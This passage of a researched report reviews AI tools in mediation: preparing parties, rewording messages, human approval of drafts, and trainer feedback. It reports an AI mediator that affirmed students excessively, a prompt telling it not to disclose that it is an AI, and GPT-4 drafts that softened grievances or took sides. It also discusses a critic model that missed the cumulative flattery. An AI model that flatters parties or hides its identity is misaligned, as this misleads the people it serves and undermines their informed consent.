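| Confidence in a good outcome for all | 3.27 to 4.07* | 3.18 to 3.91* | 3.68 to 4.09 |
| Confidence in negotiating | 3.53 to 3.87 | 2.91 to 3.82* | 3.68 to 4.41* |
| Ready to stay true to principles | 3.60 to 4.07* | 4.09 to 4.27 | 3.77 to 4.09 |
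| Change in how much the issues mattered | +0.20 | −0.36 | Not reported |
| Share of messages that affirmed the student | 36.6% | 18.9% | 16.8% |

*Statistically significant change within the group.

Bergen and Kraus call the AI's results "broadly comparable" to the human mediators'. Trust and confidence in the outcome rose by similar amounts in both groups, but they tested each group only against its own starting point. With so few students, they could easily have missed a real difference between AI and human mediators. Preparation is largely meant to help people understand the other side, and neither kind of mediator made students feel significantly better prepared to do that.

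The averages also don't seem to match the number of participants. Twenty people who each give a whole number from 1 to 5 can average 3.45 or 3.50, but not 3.47. Every average for the AI group fits 15 respondents, and every average for the human group fits 11. Some students may not have finished the survey, in which case the comparison rests on 26 people rather than 38. The averages in the second study do fit its 22 participants.

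The AI guessed what students wanted more accurately than the human mediators did. Its root mean square error was 0.61 against their 0.95, which is 36 per cent lower. This measure is the square root of the average squared gap between each guess and the true rating. If a student rates chores, guests and quiet hours at 5, 3 and 2, and the mediator guesses 4, 3 and 3, the squared gaps are 1, 0 and 1, and the error is about 0.82. Squaring makes large misses count disproportionately. This is the most promising result for the report, because a mediator can use a good ranking of someone's priorities. But the average doesn't show whether the AI ever mistook a student's firmest demand for something negotiable, and in a real case that one mistake could matter more than many accurate guesses.

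The first AI affirmed students about twice as often as the human mediators did, and some students found it "too positive". After the chat, students who had talked to the AI rated the three issues as slightly more important than before, while those who had talked to a human rated them as slightly less important. Bergen and Kraus think the AI group became more entrenched and the human group more flexible, which would fit the AI group's greater readiness to stay true to their principles. A milder reading is possible, since someone who discovers that quiet hours matter more to her than she had realised is better prepared to trade something else for them. Ratings taken just before and after a ten-minute chat can't show which reading is right.

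Other research makes the worrying interpretation more likely. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with an AI that either sided with them or did not. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and rated its answers higher, so a party's satisfaction with her preparation is a poor test of its quality. The sycophantic AI mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain the results.

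The evidence is mixed. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which a measurably sycophantic AI still drew people's choices closer together on average, and made them more accurate where there was a correct answer. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened the effect. According to the paper, conflicts between groups may be different. Also, the questions a party considers when preparing for mediation seldom have a correct answer.

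### Why the critic missed the praise

In the first study, the critic rejected only 2.6 per cent of the AI's messages. It does no harm to tell a student that her wish to avoid vacuuming is reasonable, or to tell her later that her view of guests makes sense and her worry about noise is understandable. A critic that checks whether each message is acceptable will pass all of them, even though the student has heard nothing but agreement by the end. The problem is the proportion of messages that agree with her, which can't be judged from any single message.

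The critic could have counted how often the AI agreed, because its rule against repeating an earlier phrase already required some record of the conversation. But nobody had asked it to. Bergen and Kraus conclude that checking messages one by one cannot deal with a pattern that builds up, and recommend measures that cover a whole session. A simple version would count the affirming messages so far and raise an alarm when they make up more than, say, one in five of the AI's messages.

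Their prompts suggest a second explanation. Only the second study's version told the critic to reject empty validation and challenge vague answers. The first critic had a general preference for messages that "challenge productively", but no explicit ground for rejecting praise. Some of its failure may therefore come from a missing rule rather than from the limits of reading one message at a time.

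For the second study, Bergen and Kraus changed both the dialogue module and the critic. They told the dialogue module to affirm only what would help in the negotiation and to push back where useful. It also had to ask how a roommate might see things completely differently, and how likely the student's plan was to work. The critic received the new rules, a check for excessive affirmation and the option of a warning. It now intervened on 22.2 per cent of messages, and affirmation fell to 16.8 per cent, slightly below the human mediators' rate. Because both modules changed at once, nobody can tell how much the stricter critic contributed, though Bergen and Kraus credit the dialogue prompt with more of the effect.

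The second study did not compare the two AI versions on the same group of students, and it includes no figures on how much the issues mattered afterwards. The new prompts probably reduced the praise, but the study does not show that less praise made anyone more flexible. The count of affirming messages is approximate because GPT-4o flagged them and a human removed only the wrongly flagged ones, so any that GPT-4o missed were not counted.

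Trust rose by 0.41 with the revised AI, compared with 0.67 for the first version, and the smaller rise was not statistically significant. Bergen and Kraus suspect that people used to agreeable chatbots find friction jarring. Tests of newer models suggest a similar trade-off. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, all much newer than GPT-4o, in conversations with a simulated user who pressed for agreement. The models gave in to the user or flattered them in 26 to 64 per cent of the scenarios, and 94 per cent of the cited failures came after the first reply, so a test of a single answer would miss them.

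Pulipaka and colleagues found that a prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy failures in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 27.4 to 3.1 per cent. However, the model's failures in a separate set of scenarios about acknowledging feelings rose from 0.9 to 15.5 per cent, which would be a poor trade-off for a mediator's assistant. A third prompt asked for both firmness and warmth, and reduced sycophancy to 8.2 per cent without making the replies colder. The researchers had tuned this prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere, but the results suggest that a trainer revising such a prompt should measure both sycophancy and how well the model acknowledges feelings.

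### An AI that introduces itself as the mediator

In their dialogue prompt, Bergen and Kraus told the AI to introduce itself as the participant's mediator and not to mention being an AI, but to answer honestly if asked directly. The students had given informed consent to take part in a study with ethical approval. A party in a real dispute has not, and she can't agree to talk to an AI if she believes it is a person. The family mediation standards call for informed consent before a mediator uses such tools. An honest answer on request does not meet that requirement, because she may never think to ask.

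A party who isn't told that she is talking to an AI will probably find out when a human mediator arrives with a report on her. By then she has told a machine things that she may have meant for one person. It may still be tempting not to tell her, because Kumar and colleagues cite earlier findings that people feel less heard once they learn that a supportive message came from an AI. If any students in the study thought they were talking to a human, their trust scores also partly measure trust in an imagined person.

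The remedy is an opening message that identifies the AI, names the mediator who will read its report, and offers a conversation with her instead. This message might lower initial trust, and the only way to find out is to repeat the study with it.

### What to check in the report

Bergen and Kraus did not run a joint session or ask mediators to work from the reports, though they plan to do both. Nobody yet knows whether mediators notice when a report is wrong, or whether a report leads to a better agreement. Bergen and Kraus warn that a summary may misrepresent a party's interests and that mediators may rely on it too much.

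Social workers already have some experience of checking AI's work. According to Eichler (2026), researchers interviewed 39 of them across 17 councils for an Ada Lovelace Institute study of AI transcription tools, and heard very different views about how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for checking them. Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice?* describes errors that social workers had caught in AI-written records, including garbled names and false reports of suicidal thoughts. It also argues that managers should let staff use the time saved on writing for reviewing, rather than absorb it as an efficiency gain. Mediators could reasonably ask for similar time to review AI output.

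In an invented case, Nora shares a flat with two men. She tells the AI that weekend guests are fine, she supposes, but that she doesn't sleep when Tom's brother stays over. The AI's report lists guests as an area where she is flexible and quiet hours as non-negotiable. It describes her as anxious and suggests opening the joint session by asking how she has been sleeping.

The mediator should first compare each claim in the report with Nora's own words, so she needs Nora's permission to read the transcript. "I suppose" is weak consent, but the report describes it as flexibility. Nora never called quiet hours non-negotiable, and the AI apparently guessed that noise keeps her awake.

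The report leaves out Tom's brother. He may play music at two in the morning, or Nora may be afraid of him, and the mediator has to know which before she puts everyone in a room. Bergen and Kraus's template has no heading for safety, although screening for violence is one of the main reasons to speak to people alone.

In NVC terms, "anxious" is an evaluation, and it could influence the mediator's view of Nora before they meet. The observation behind it is that Nora doesn't sleep when one particular man is in the flat. The suggested opening question would also reveal to Tom something Nora said in private. The template doesn't separate what the mediator may repeat from what she may not, so she has to mark this herself, and even more carefully if she has three such reports.

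The mediator should also read the AI's side of the conversation. The template covers only the party, so a mediator who relied on the reports in the first study would not have learned how much the AI praised people. If the AI has told Nora four times that her position is completely fair, the mediator will want to know before asking her to move from it.

The mediator can read the transcript of a ten-minute chat in a few minutes. The transcript won't cover what happens when Tom's brother stays, so the mediator still has to ring Nora and ask.

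## AI suggestions during a session, approved by a human

Once the parties are writing to each other, the mediator has no time to study a transcript or call someone. If she approves every AI message before it is sent, she can still stop a bad one, but she has to judge each draft while the parties wait. *LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, an experimental chat platform for small disputes over things like debts and purchases.

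### A complaint about a leak

LLMediator first used GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, to reword messages. When a party was about to send a message containing an offensive word, or asked for help, LLMediator passed the message to GPT-4 with an instruction to make it less confrontational but keep the content. The sender could then send the new version, edit it or send the original, so the party, not the mediator, approved the wording.

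GPT-4's second task was drafting messages for the mediator. When she pressed a button, it wrote a draft based on the ten latest messages. She could send the draft, edit it, or type an instruction, such as "ask about insurance", to get another draft. An experimental third feature sent the AI's messages straight to the parties.

One published example of rewording is a complaint about a water leak. The sender swears, says she reported the leak weeks ago "and you did nothing", and demands a repair, threatening to go to court otherwise. In GPT-4's version, she reminds the recipient that she brought up the leak a few weeks ago and says it would be great to find a solution before considering legal action.

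Westermann and colleagues thought that GPT-4 generally kept the important elements of a message, but in this case it lost the main one, that nobody has done anything about the leak. "Fix it" was rude, but the recipient knew what to do, whereas finding a solution could mean almost anything. ChatGPT's polite requests in Kato's trial had the same fault. In another example, a lender tells a friend who hasn't repaid her that their friendship is over, but the rewording appeals to him "as friends". A third rewording, about an overhanging tree, kept the sender's accusation that the neighbour should have acted sooner, so a reviewer can't assume that the AI always softens too much.

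Suppose the message about the leak is from a tenant to her landlord, and a mediator sees it before it goes out. If the mediator accepts the AI's draft, the landlord gets a mild reminder and may put the leak on next month's list. If the mediator lets the original through, he will probably respond to the swearing. So she compares the draft with the original phrase by phrase and puts back what is missing: "I told you about the leak weeks ago and it still hasn't been fixed. I want you to repair it, and if you don't, I will go to court."

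This version removes the insults and restores the grievance, but it differs slightly from what the tenant wrote. The landlord may have called a plumber who never turned up, which would count as doing something. The mediator doesn't know whether that happened, so she shows the tenant the new wording and asks whether it is right and when the tenant wants the repair done. The tenant replies that nobody has come to look in five weeks and that she wants it fixed by Friday. Both go into the message, the tenant approves it, and the landlord reads it. The tenant needs to give final approval because the message carries her name, and a mediator who made it harsher or softer without her approval would be speaking for one side.

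A certified NVC trainer would correctly hear "you did nothing" as an evaluation. The AI's draft contains no evaluation and blames nobody, so at a glance it could pass as good NVC. Her training helps only if she also looks for the observation behind the accusation, which is "nobody has come in five weeks". That complaint is stronger than the accusation and harder to dispute.

In another of the example disputes, a landlord insists that his tenant never told him about a leak. GPT-4's draft for the mediator suggests that there has been a misunderstanding, and includes questions about when and how the tenant reported the leak and whether the landlord could have overlooked her message. The questions are good, but the misunderstanding is a guess, since one of them may be lying. The mediator can delete the sentence about a misunderstanding and send the rest.

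Some drafts need more than a deletion. In a dispute over a camera that broke in the post, the mediator asked only for a message requesting details of the camera. GPT-4's draft also said to the seller that the packaging was partly responsible. This took the buyer's side, although GPT-4 had been instructed to stay neutral. Westermann and colleagues noted this themselves. They also warned that a draft might anchor the mediator to one approach when another would work better, and that she might start relying on the drafts to know what the parties had written. The arrangement assumes that checking a draft is faster than writing one, which they had not tested with mediators or with people in a real dispute.

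### What the blind comparison compared

A year later, Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024), in *Robots in the Middle*, compared messages written by GPT-4o with messages written by people. They invented 50 disputes about matters such as lost parcels, noise and land, each with four messages between two parties. Some disputes were angry, and others were confused, deadlocked or full of conflicting evidence.

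The human writers, all co-authors of the paper, first chose one to three types of intervention from a Canadian government list of 13, which includes narrowing the issues and suggesting a break. They then wrote a message based on those types. GPT-4o also did both tasks, but it wrote its message from the types the human had chosen, so that differences in wording would not come from different choices. Evaluators judged each pair without knowing which one came from GPT-4o.

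Evaluators rated GPT-4o's choice of intervention as better than or equal to the human's in 62 per cent of the disputes. It was better in 22, equal in nine and worse in 19. GPT-4o did much better on the messages. Evaluators preferred its message in 60 per cent of cases and rated the two equal in another 24 per cent, which gives the paper's headline figure of 84 per cent. They found the AI's messages smoother and clearer. The human writers misunderstood the disputes more often and sometimes declared who was at fault. Tan and colleagues found no invented facts or harmful content in the AI's messages.

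None of the writers or evaluators had training in mediation, and none was a native speaker of English. So the study shows that untrained evaluators rated GPT-4o's messages above those written by other untrained people. Today's models would probably beat untrained writers by a wider margin. A trained mediator might also write better messages than the co-authors did, and might judge the messages differently.

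In one dispute, party A wants party B to delete a picture of A from social media, and B makes fun of the request. The human writer told B to delete it because keeping it was illegal, which is a ruling rather than mediation. GPT-4o proposed that B post a picture that both would find funny instead. The evaluator preferred GPT-4o's message, which is friendlier but never mentions deleting the picture, A's only request. A mediator reviewing the draft could add that in a few seconds.

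Tan and colleagues compared AI alone with people alone, so they did not test AI suggestions approved by a human. Each dispute ended after one intervention. Nobody had to decide when to step in, and no party replied.

### Trials with peer supporters, tutors and counsellors

The best evidence on approved suggestions comes from helpers who aren't mediators. In *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with 300 users of TalkLife, an online peer support platform. Each participant answered ten real posts from people in distress. One group could ask an AI to suggest changes to their draft replies, such as adding a sentence or replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!".

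Replies from the group with AI scored 19.6 per cent higher on expressed empathy, as measured by another AI (1.77 against 1.48 on a scale of 0 to 6). Other TalkLife users preferred the AI group's replies in 47 per cent of comparisons and the other group's in 37 per cent, with the rest tied. The gain in the AI-measured score was about 39 per cent among participants who found such replies hard to write and 12 per cent among the others.

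The people who wrote the posts never saw the replies, so nobody knows whether the replies would have made them feel better. One participant complained that the AI kept producing suggestions that implied the participant had been through the same thing as the person in distress. A mediator who approved a sentence like that would be making a false claim about her own life.

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested whether giving tutors AI suggestions helped their pupils. The researchers randomly gave about half of 783 online maths tutors a button that produced three suggested replies to a pupil's mistake. The tutor could edit them, ask for new ones or pick another teaching strategy. Over seven weeks, pupils passed the short test at the end of a session 66 per cent of the time when their tutor had the button and 62 per cent when not. Among pupils of the lowest-rated tutors,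 the pass rate was 65 per cent with the button and 56 per cent without it.

Tutors with the button asked pupils to explain their thinking more often and gave generic praise less often. They also reported that some suggestions were "too smart" for the children and needed simplifying. Wang and colleagues found no significant gain in end-of-year test scores, but most pupils had switched between tutors with and without the button, which made a gain hard to detect.

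Later work with crisis counsellors is closer to mediation, because the conversations are tense and a wrong sentence can do serious harm. *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system* (Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a tool that showed counsellors the five most similar moments from earlier, successful chats. The tool had no significant effect on counsellors' confidence in their abilities. Counsellors used it often in long conversations, and Salmi and colleagues took this as a sign that counsellors might want such help in difficult cases.

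The largest body of evidence on the approval step comes from a study with no control group. Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, studied a WhatsApp hotline in India where counsellors could ask an AI for a complete draft and then send, edit or discard it. Of 56 counsellors who answered a survey, 55 found it helpful, and about four in five reported less stress. Some said it caught things they had missed, such as the absence of a client's husband from her story.

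The researchers also examined 27,778 drafts that counsellors had changed substantially before sending. Counsellors deleted a question in more than half of these drafts, removed an expression of empathy in a third, and added one in only 7.5 per cent. Counsellors the researchers observed often cut early questions to let the client lead, and others complained that the AI moved to solutions too soon. In Sharma's trial, more empathy counted as success, but these counsellors evidently thought the AI often supplied too much.

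The edited drafts made up 29.5 per cent of the messages examined. Pham and colleagues grouped rejected drafts with those sent nearly unchanged, so their figures don't show how often counsellors simply accepted what the AI wrote. The researchers also did not measure how clients fared.

Mediators can apply some of these findings. Suggestions seem to help the least skilled helpers most, so a new mediator or an NVC trainer with little experience of disputes may gain more than a veteran. People do edit suggestions when they can, but that doesn't show how many errors they miss.

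The benefit to the parties is much less certain, because each of these helpers was helping only one person. "It must be a real struggle" comforts someone who is alone with a counsellor. If a mediator writes it to the tenant in a joint chat, the landlord may think the mediator has taken the tenant's side. A tutor's suggestion can also be judged against a right answer, and the pupil's success doesn't harm anyone else. A mediator's message may make one party feel understood by making the other concede. A useful trial would have to ask both parties about fairness and check months later whether they had kept their agreement.

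### What 21 mediators wanted

Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed 21 mediators, who had nearly 14 years of experience on average, and 16 of them wanted AI that could help during a session without taking over. Ten wanted live notes or suggested questions. One imagined a running list of the issues and the interests behind them, and another wanted ideas when the parties got stuck. Eight wanted help writing up the agreement, which one said could take up to seven hours in a complicated case.

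One mediator, whom the paper calls Ivy, asked for a "tone-meter" that would catch hostile sentences and rephrase them. In her example, one parent swears at the other and tells him that he knew he was supposed to pick up the children. Her calmer version, "I thought you were picking up our child," turns a broken promise into a possible mix-up. Evidently an experienced mediator can lose a grievance when rephrasing, as GPT-4 can, and she might approve a draft like this one without noticing the problem.

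The interviewees disagreed most about whether AI should suggest outcomes. Sophie, a divorce mediator, finds that people overestimate their chances in court and feels unable to tell them so. She would like an AI to give them the odds as a "second voice". Lina had seen an AI suggest a settlement figure, which anchored the negotiation, and progress stalled.

Requiring approval before sending would have let a mediator hold the figure back or try it out privately with each side. It would also undermine part of Sophie's plan. Unless she reads the AI's estimate first, nobody has checked it, but if she reads it and lets it through, she has in effect told the parties their odds herself, and they can fairly ask her to justify the estimate.

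Garcia Ayala and colleagues make a broader version of this argument. They found that mediators already struggle with unseen administrative and emotional work, with situations their training doesn't cover, and with leading people they can't command. They then designed three imaginary AI agents to help with real cases from the interviews, and concluded that with each one the same struggles would return in the form of extra work managing and defending the agent.

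Their most convincing case concerns a business dispute in which one side's lawyer seemed more interested in fighting than settling. The mediator, Noah, responded by focusing on the executives in the room. The imaginary agent would display each side's position on a screen and mark where agreement looked possible. But it would treat the lawyer's extreme demand as sincere, and the gap on the screen would widen. Noah would then have to either leave the misleading picture up or remove the demand in front of everyone and appear to take sides.

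The screening agent would watch for signs of violence between partners and tell the mediator to stop if the risk seemed too high. Stopping could block a victim who has knowingly chosen a quick settlement to get out of a marriage. The agent could also mistake a calm abuser for the reasonable partner.

The third case is weaker. Caleb and a junior colleague, Jose, were mediating between Central American and Armenian students. Jose slipped into Spanish slang with the Central American students and got caught up in their emotions. The agent would privately warn mediators who strayed from their agreed plan. Garcia Ayala and colleagues object that a warning would have interrupted a necessary attempt to build rapport. Yet by Caleb's account the Armenian students withdrew and the mediation stalled, so a private warning might have helped Jose.

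Nobody has built these agents, so the extra work is only a prediction. The crisis counsellors' survey suggests otherwise, since most of them felt less stressed with the AI, but counsellors never have to defend a draft to two opposing parties at once, as a mediator may have to.

Garcia Ayala and colleagues ultimately favour narrower tools, such as one that shows any evidence of coercion in the session when the mediator asks for it. In *CAIA in Practice*, Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues (2026) describe a similar approach in email counselling. They gave 34 counsellors an assistant that wrote nothing to clients. It gave counsellors summaries, hypotheses about the case and suggested next steps, and many points in the summaries linked to the client's own words.

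Over four weeks of exchanges with students who played clients, the counsellors opened the suggestions and hypotheses most often. In early tests, when the system drew on counselling literature to map a client's relationships, it added people who didn't exist, so Steigerwald and colleagues removed that source. Notes like these still need checking, but the mediator writes her own message, so a mistake reaches the parties only if she repeats it.

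### When several people write at once

Approval is harder to organise in a group. *From Chaos to Innovation* (Johnson, Becker and colleagues, 2026) studied nine families, nearly all represented by two parents, who spent four weeks using a supposed AI assistant called Nova in a group chat. Three researchers produced Nova's replies. One put the request to ChatGPT or Gemini, the second edited the answer, and the third adapted it to the family and posted it.

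The chats quickly became chaotic, even though the couples were not in a dispute. Parents typed at the same time about different things, and within twenty minutes one couple had covered house-hunting, a holiday and potty training. The researchers had ruled out separate threads, which must have made this worse. In a mediation, a draft that answers one party's point but not the other's can look like favouritism, even if the second message arrived while the mediator was editing. She would need to reread the chat before sending the draft, and perhaps start again.

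*Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) describes a workshop in which 12 students worked through a scripted disagreement in a chat that included an AI mediator. They felt that the AI softened the disagreement and made it easier to concede, which is welcome if the person who concedes was wrong or didn't much care. The students also imagined an AI that would advise or challenge a team, but the more active its role became, the more they doubted its neutrality and wondered who would be accountable for it. If a human approves the AI's messages, that person is clearly accountable for them.

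### Waiting, and wondering who is writing

With practice, the three researchers behind Nova could send a reply in about a minute. At that rate, thirty approved messages would add half an hour to a session, and a lone mediator might well be slower. Johnson and colleagues had to ask the families to be patient. The delay matters little when parties write to each other over several days, as they can on a platform like LLMediator. In a live quarrel, someone can send three more angry messages in a minute, though the wait can also give them time to calm down.

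The demand on the mediator's attention is harder to plan for. While she compares a draft with the original, she isn't watching the parties, and if they are in the room with her, they can see that. Most of the counsellors interviewed in India turned to the AI when they felt overloaded, and one valued the time it gave her to think. But another, with less than six months' experience, preferred not to use it in high-risk cases because she could write a better response in the time she would spend waiting. The AI was also less accurate when counsellors handled several cases at once, which is when they would most want to rely on it.

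AI suggestions also raise doubts about whose words the parties are reading. "They're still not my sentences," one counsellor told Pham and colleagues, and 18 of the 20 they interviewed had similar worries. Nine of the 56 counsellors surveyed mentioned clients asking whether they were an AI, and some used the AI less after that happened. Clients at the same hotline suspected the same in 1.5 per cent of conversations that involved no AI, so a mediator who writes every word herself may also face this suspicion. A change of human editors can be noticeable too. When a different team took over editing Nova in the fourth week, some families noticed the change in style and were concerned.

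When AI suggests wording in a mediation, people may doubt the other party's sincerity as well as the mediator's. A landlord who gets a composed message about a leak from a tenant he knows is furious may wonder whether she means it, and an apology that the AI might have written means less than a clumsy one that is certainly hers. A short note could disclose that she used AI to reword the message and approved the result, so he would know that the facts and the request are hers. But he still wouldn't know how angry she is, which he needs to know when deciding whether the repair can wait until next month.

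## Reviewing sessions afterwards and correcting the AI

Reviewing sessions afterwards can improve future ones only if the reviewer's criticism of bad answers changes what the AI writes. Kato wanted certified trainers to teach the AI to tell good answers from bad, but he did not specify how the system would incorporate their judgement.

### One flawed answer

In an invented case, Priya and her neighbour Colin are arguing about parking in an online chat with an AI mediator. Priya writes that Colin blocks her drive on purpose and has no respect for anybody. The AI rewords this as "I feel disrespected when you block my drive, because I need respect. Could you please be more considerate?" Colin answers that he is perfectly considerate, and the argument gets worse.

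The trainer who reviews the session marks the passage, with enough surrounding text to show what the AI had to go on. She then labels it using a rubric, a written list of criteria that describes what each score means, because a label like "bad" wouldn't help whoever has to fix the system. Two of the rubric's labels fit: an accusation presented as a feeling, and a request without a concrete action. She grades the fault as clumsy wording rather than a serious error because it didn't reveal anything confidential or commit anyone to anything.

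Next she writes down her reason. "Disrespected" describes what Colin supposedly did, and Priya hasn't yet said what she feels or what she wants him to do. Without this note, someone might ban the word "disrespected", and the AI would write "disregarded" instead.

The trainer also supplies the answer she would have preferred. The best answer here is to ask Priya, before anything goes to Colin, "What happens when his car is there, and what would you like him to do?" If the trainer instead wrote a better NVC sentence, perhaps about Priya's worry that she will be late for work, the trainer would be inventing a reason, as ChatGPT did in Kato's trial.

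Finally, someone changes the system and tries Priya's message again several times, because the AI's wording varies between runs. They should also try similar messages and some that the old version handled well, because Priya's message alone would not reveal whether the change had made other replies worse. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) labels a revision "ignored" if it disregards the criticism, and a "regression" if it fixes the fault but badly damages something else. A likely regression here is an AI that asks questions all the time, even when a party has already explained that she missed a hospital appointment and wants the drive clear by eight.

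### Four things people call learning

The trainer's correction can enter the system in several ways, and people tend to call all of them learning.

| Correction | What it changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A remark within one chat | The text the model reads before its next reply | Until the chat ends, unless the service saves it for later chats |
| A new rule or example in the prompt | The text at the start of every session | Until someone edits the prompt |
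| Fine-tuning on expert answers | The model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output | As long as the service uses that version of the model |
| A fixed test set | Nothing in the AI | As long as someone keeps it, through any change of prompt or model |

An AI may fail to apply a correction even within the chat where it was given. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, found that leading models struggled to use corrective feedback on hard reasoning tasks, though training improved this dramatically. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) proposes that an expert edit the flawed answer directly, delete whatever depended on the error, and let the model continue from there. A mediator could edit the AI's running notes in the same way. If she corrects "Priya needs respect" in the notes, the mistake is no longer in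 the text the AI uses to write its next draft.

A prompt is easy to read and undo, but fine-tuning is harder to undo because it continues the model's training on examples, such as conversations paired with the answers trainers preferred. Nobody can simply delete one example from the trained model. The service should keep the examples because it will have to fine-tune again when it moves to a newer model.

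In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) had two licensed practitioners score simulated cognitive behavioural therapy sessions, then used those scores to check an AI judge. They then trained a small model through conversations with simulated patients, rewarding the conversations that the judge scored highly. In their tests, this fine-tuning by trial and reward worked better than fine-tuning on example answers or automatically improving the prompt.

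The practitioners then rated 20 new sessions from each version without knowing which version each came from. Average skill rose from 0.15 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, or from about 0.9 to 3.4 on the original scale from 0 to 6, where 3 means satisfactory. The average rate of safety violations fell from 0.38 to 0.20. But the model failed to address abuse in a fifth of sessions both before and after training, which would matter a lot in family mediation.

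Test cases must stay out of the prompt and the training data. Once Priya's message is an example in the prompt, a good answer to it no longer shows that the AI can handle new messages. The trainer therefore needs several cases with the same fault, some for correcting the AI and others for testing it.

### NVC rules in a system prompt

Adding a rule to the prompt is the cheapest correction that lasts beyond one chat. Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints*, tested seven such rules together. The rules include describing observable facts, acknowledging feelings without endorsing blame, and asking questions before giving advice when important details are missing. Sun and colleagues preferred a prompt to fine-tuning because it costs less, requires no training data and works with different models.

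They gave the rules to three small open models and compared each with the same model under an ordinary prompt. Three different AI models played the users, and the researchers ranked them by how firmly they held on to their grievances. Each user opened with a complaint about someone, such as a colleague or relative, and talked to the assistant for five turns. The researchers ran 500 conversations for each combination. DeepSeek-V3, another AI model, then scored the change in the user from −2 (new hostility or a refusal to talk) to +2 (joint problem-solving or a calmer state).

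Average scores improved in all nine combinations. With the most stubborn user, the share of conversations that escalated fell from 64.4 to 56.4 per cent for Llama 3.1, from 70.0 to 62.0 per cent for Qwen3-VL, and from 83.8 to 76.4 per cent for Mistral. For Llama and Qwen, most of that drop was matched by a rise in stalemates. The least stubborn user calmed down in more than nine out of ten conversations under either prompt.

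An eight-point drop is a good result for a page of text, though most conversations with the stubborn user still got worse. The drop may have little to do with NVC, because Sun and colleagues didn't test a prompt that only told the AI to stay calm and ask before advising. Each user was complaining about someone absent, so the assistant never had to be fair to an opponent who was reading the conversation.

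The paper's example of a manager angry about a missed deadline shows why it helps to read transcripts. According to the paper, the ordinary assistant went straight to practical solutions, and the manager responded with threats of "consequences". But in the abridged transcript, that assistant begins by acknowledging the manager's frustration and asking what happened. The word "consequences" appears in the conversation with the NVC rules, where the manager ends by asking how to make sure the employee understands the consequences. That conversation got the top score of +2, though a trainer might well have given it less.

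### Labels for violent and nonviolent turns

To correct an AI systematically, a service needs labels that different reviewers apply in the same way. *Words Like Knives* (Shen, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) takes its labels from Rosenberg. Five mark what NVC regards as violent communication: moral judgements, comparisons, denial of responsibility, demands, and talk of what people deserve. Another five, the four NVC components and empathy, mark nonviolent turns.

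The researchers used GPT-4 to write 5,772 conversations between friends, relatives and partners. Each conversation came with two backstories, one that made a chosen character look good and one that made the same character look bad. Crowdworkers rated and labelled every turn in 120 of the conversations, and none of them saw both kinds of backstory. They were ordinary online workers, so the study does not show how certified trainers would use the labels.

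People rated the same turns as more problematic when the character had the unflattering backstory. For example, a mother who tells her daughter "You should spend more time at home with me" could be expressing grief or trying to control her. The backstory's effect was small for single turns, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, and roughly twice as large for the conversation as a whole.

Shen and colleagues then gave the rating task to GPT-4o, Llama 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three were better at spotting problematic turns when they had the whole conversation. The backstory helped much less reliably. Llama 4's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure out of 100, fell from 52.8 to 37.4 when the model was given the unflattering backstory. The models also mostly overestimated how good a message would make the listener feel. Newer models may have overcome these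 weaknesses, but a human reviewer still needs the history, because Priya's complaint means something different if Colin has blocked her drive once than if he has done it for three years.

### Measuring agreement between trainers

The two crowdworkers who rated each version of a conversation agreed about 80 per cent of the time. That may sound reassuring, but two people who accept nearly everything will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

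kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two trainers judge the same 100 AI answers. They agree on accepting 70 and rejecting 10, so their observed agreement is 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Of the other 20, each trainer accepts 10 that the other rejects.

Each trainer has accepted 80 answers and rejected 20. If they had made those decisions at random, both would have accepted an answer 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the time and both would have rejected it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68. Observed agreement is 0.80, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

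At least one trainer rejected 30 of the answers, but both rejected only ten. Since rejected answers lead to corrections, the AI would change in quite different ways depending on who reviewed it. Kappa also depends on how common bad answers are. If the trainers had both accepted 40 of the answers and both rejected another 40, the same 80 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. A service should therefore report the counts as well as kappa. Shen's crowdworkers agreed about 80 per cent of the time, but scored only between 0.34 and 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that also works for rating scales and more than two raters.

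Low agreement may come from a vague rubric, which the trainers can rewrite, or from a real difference of opinion. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to invented mental health messages, after 90 minutes of practice with a shared rubric. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers rather than the raters, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors they rated. Anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Disagreement was greatest on answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, though the differences between topics were modest.

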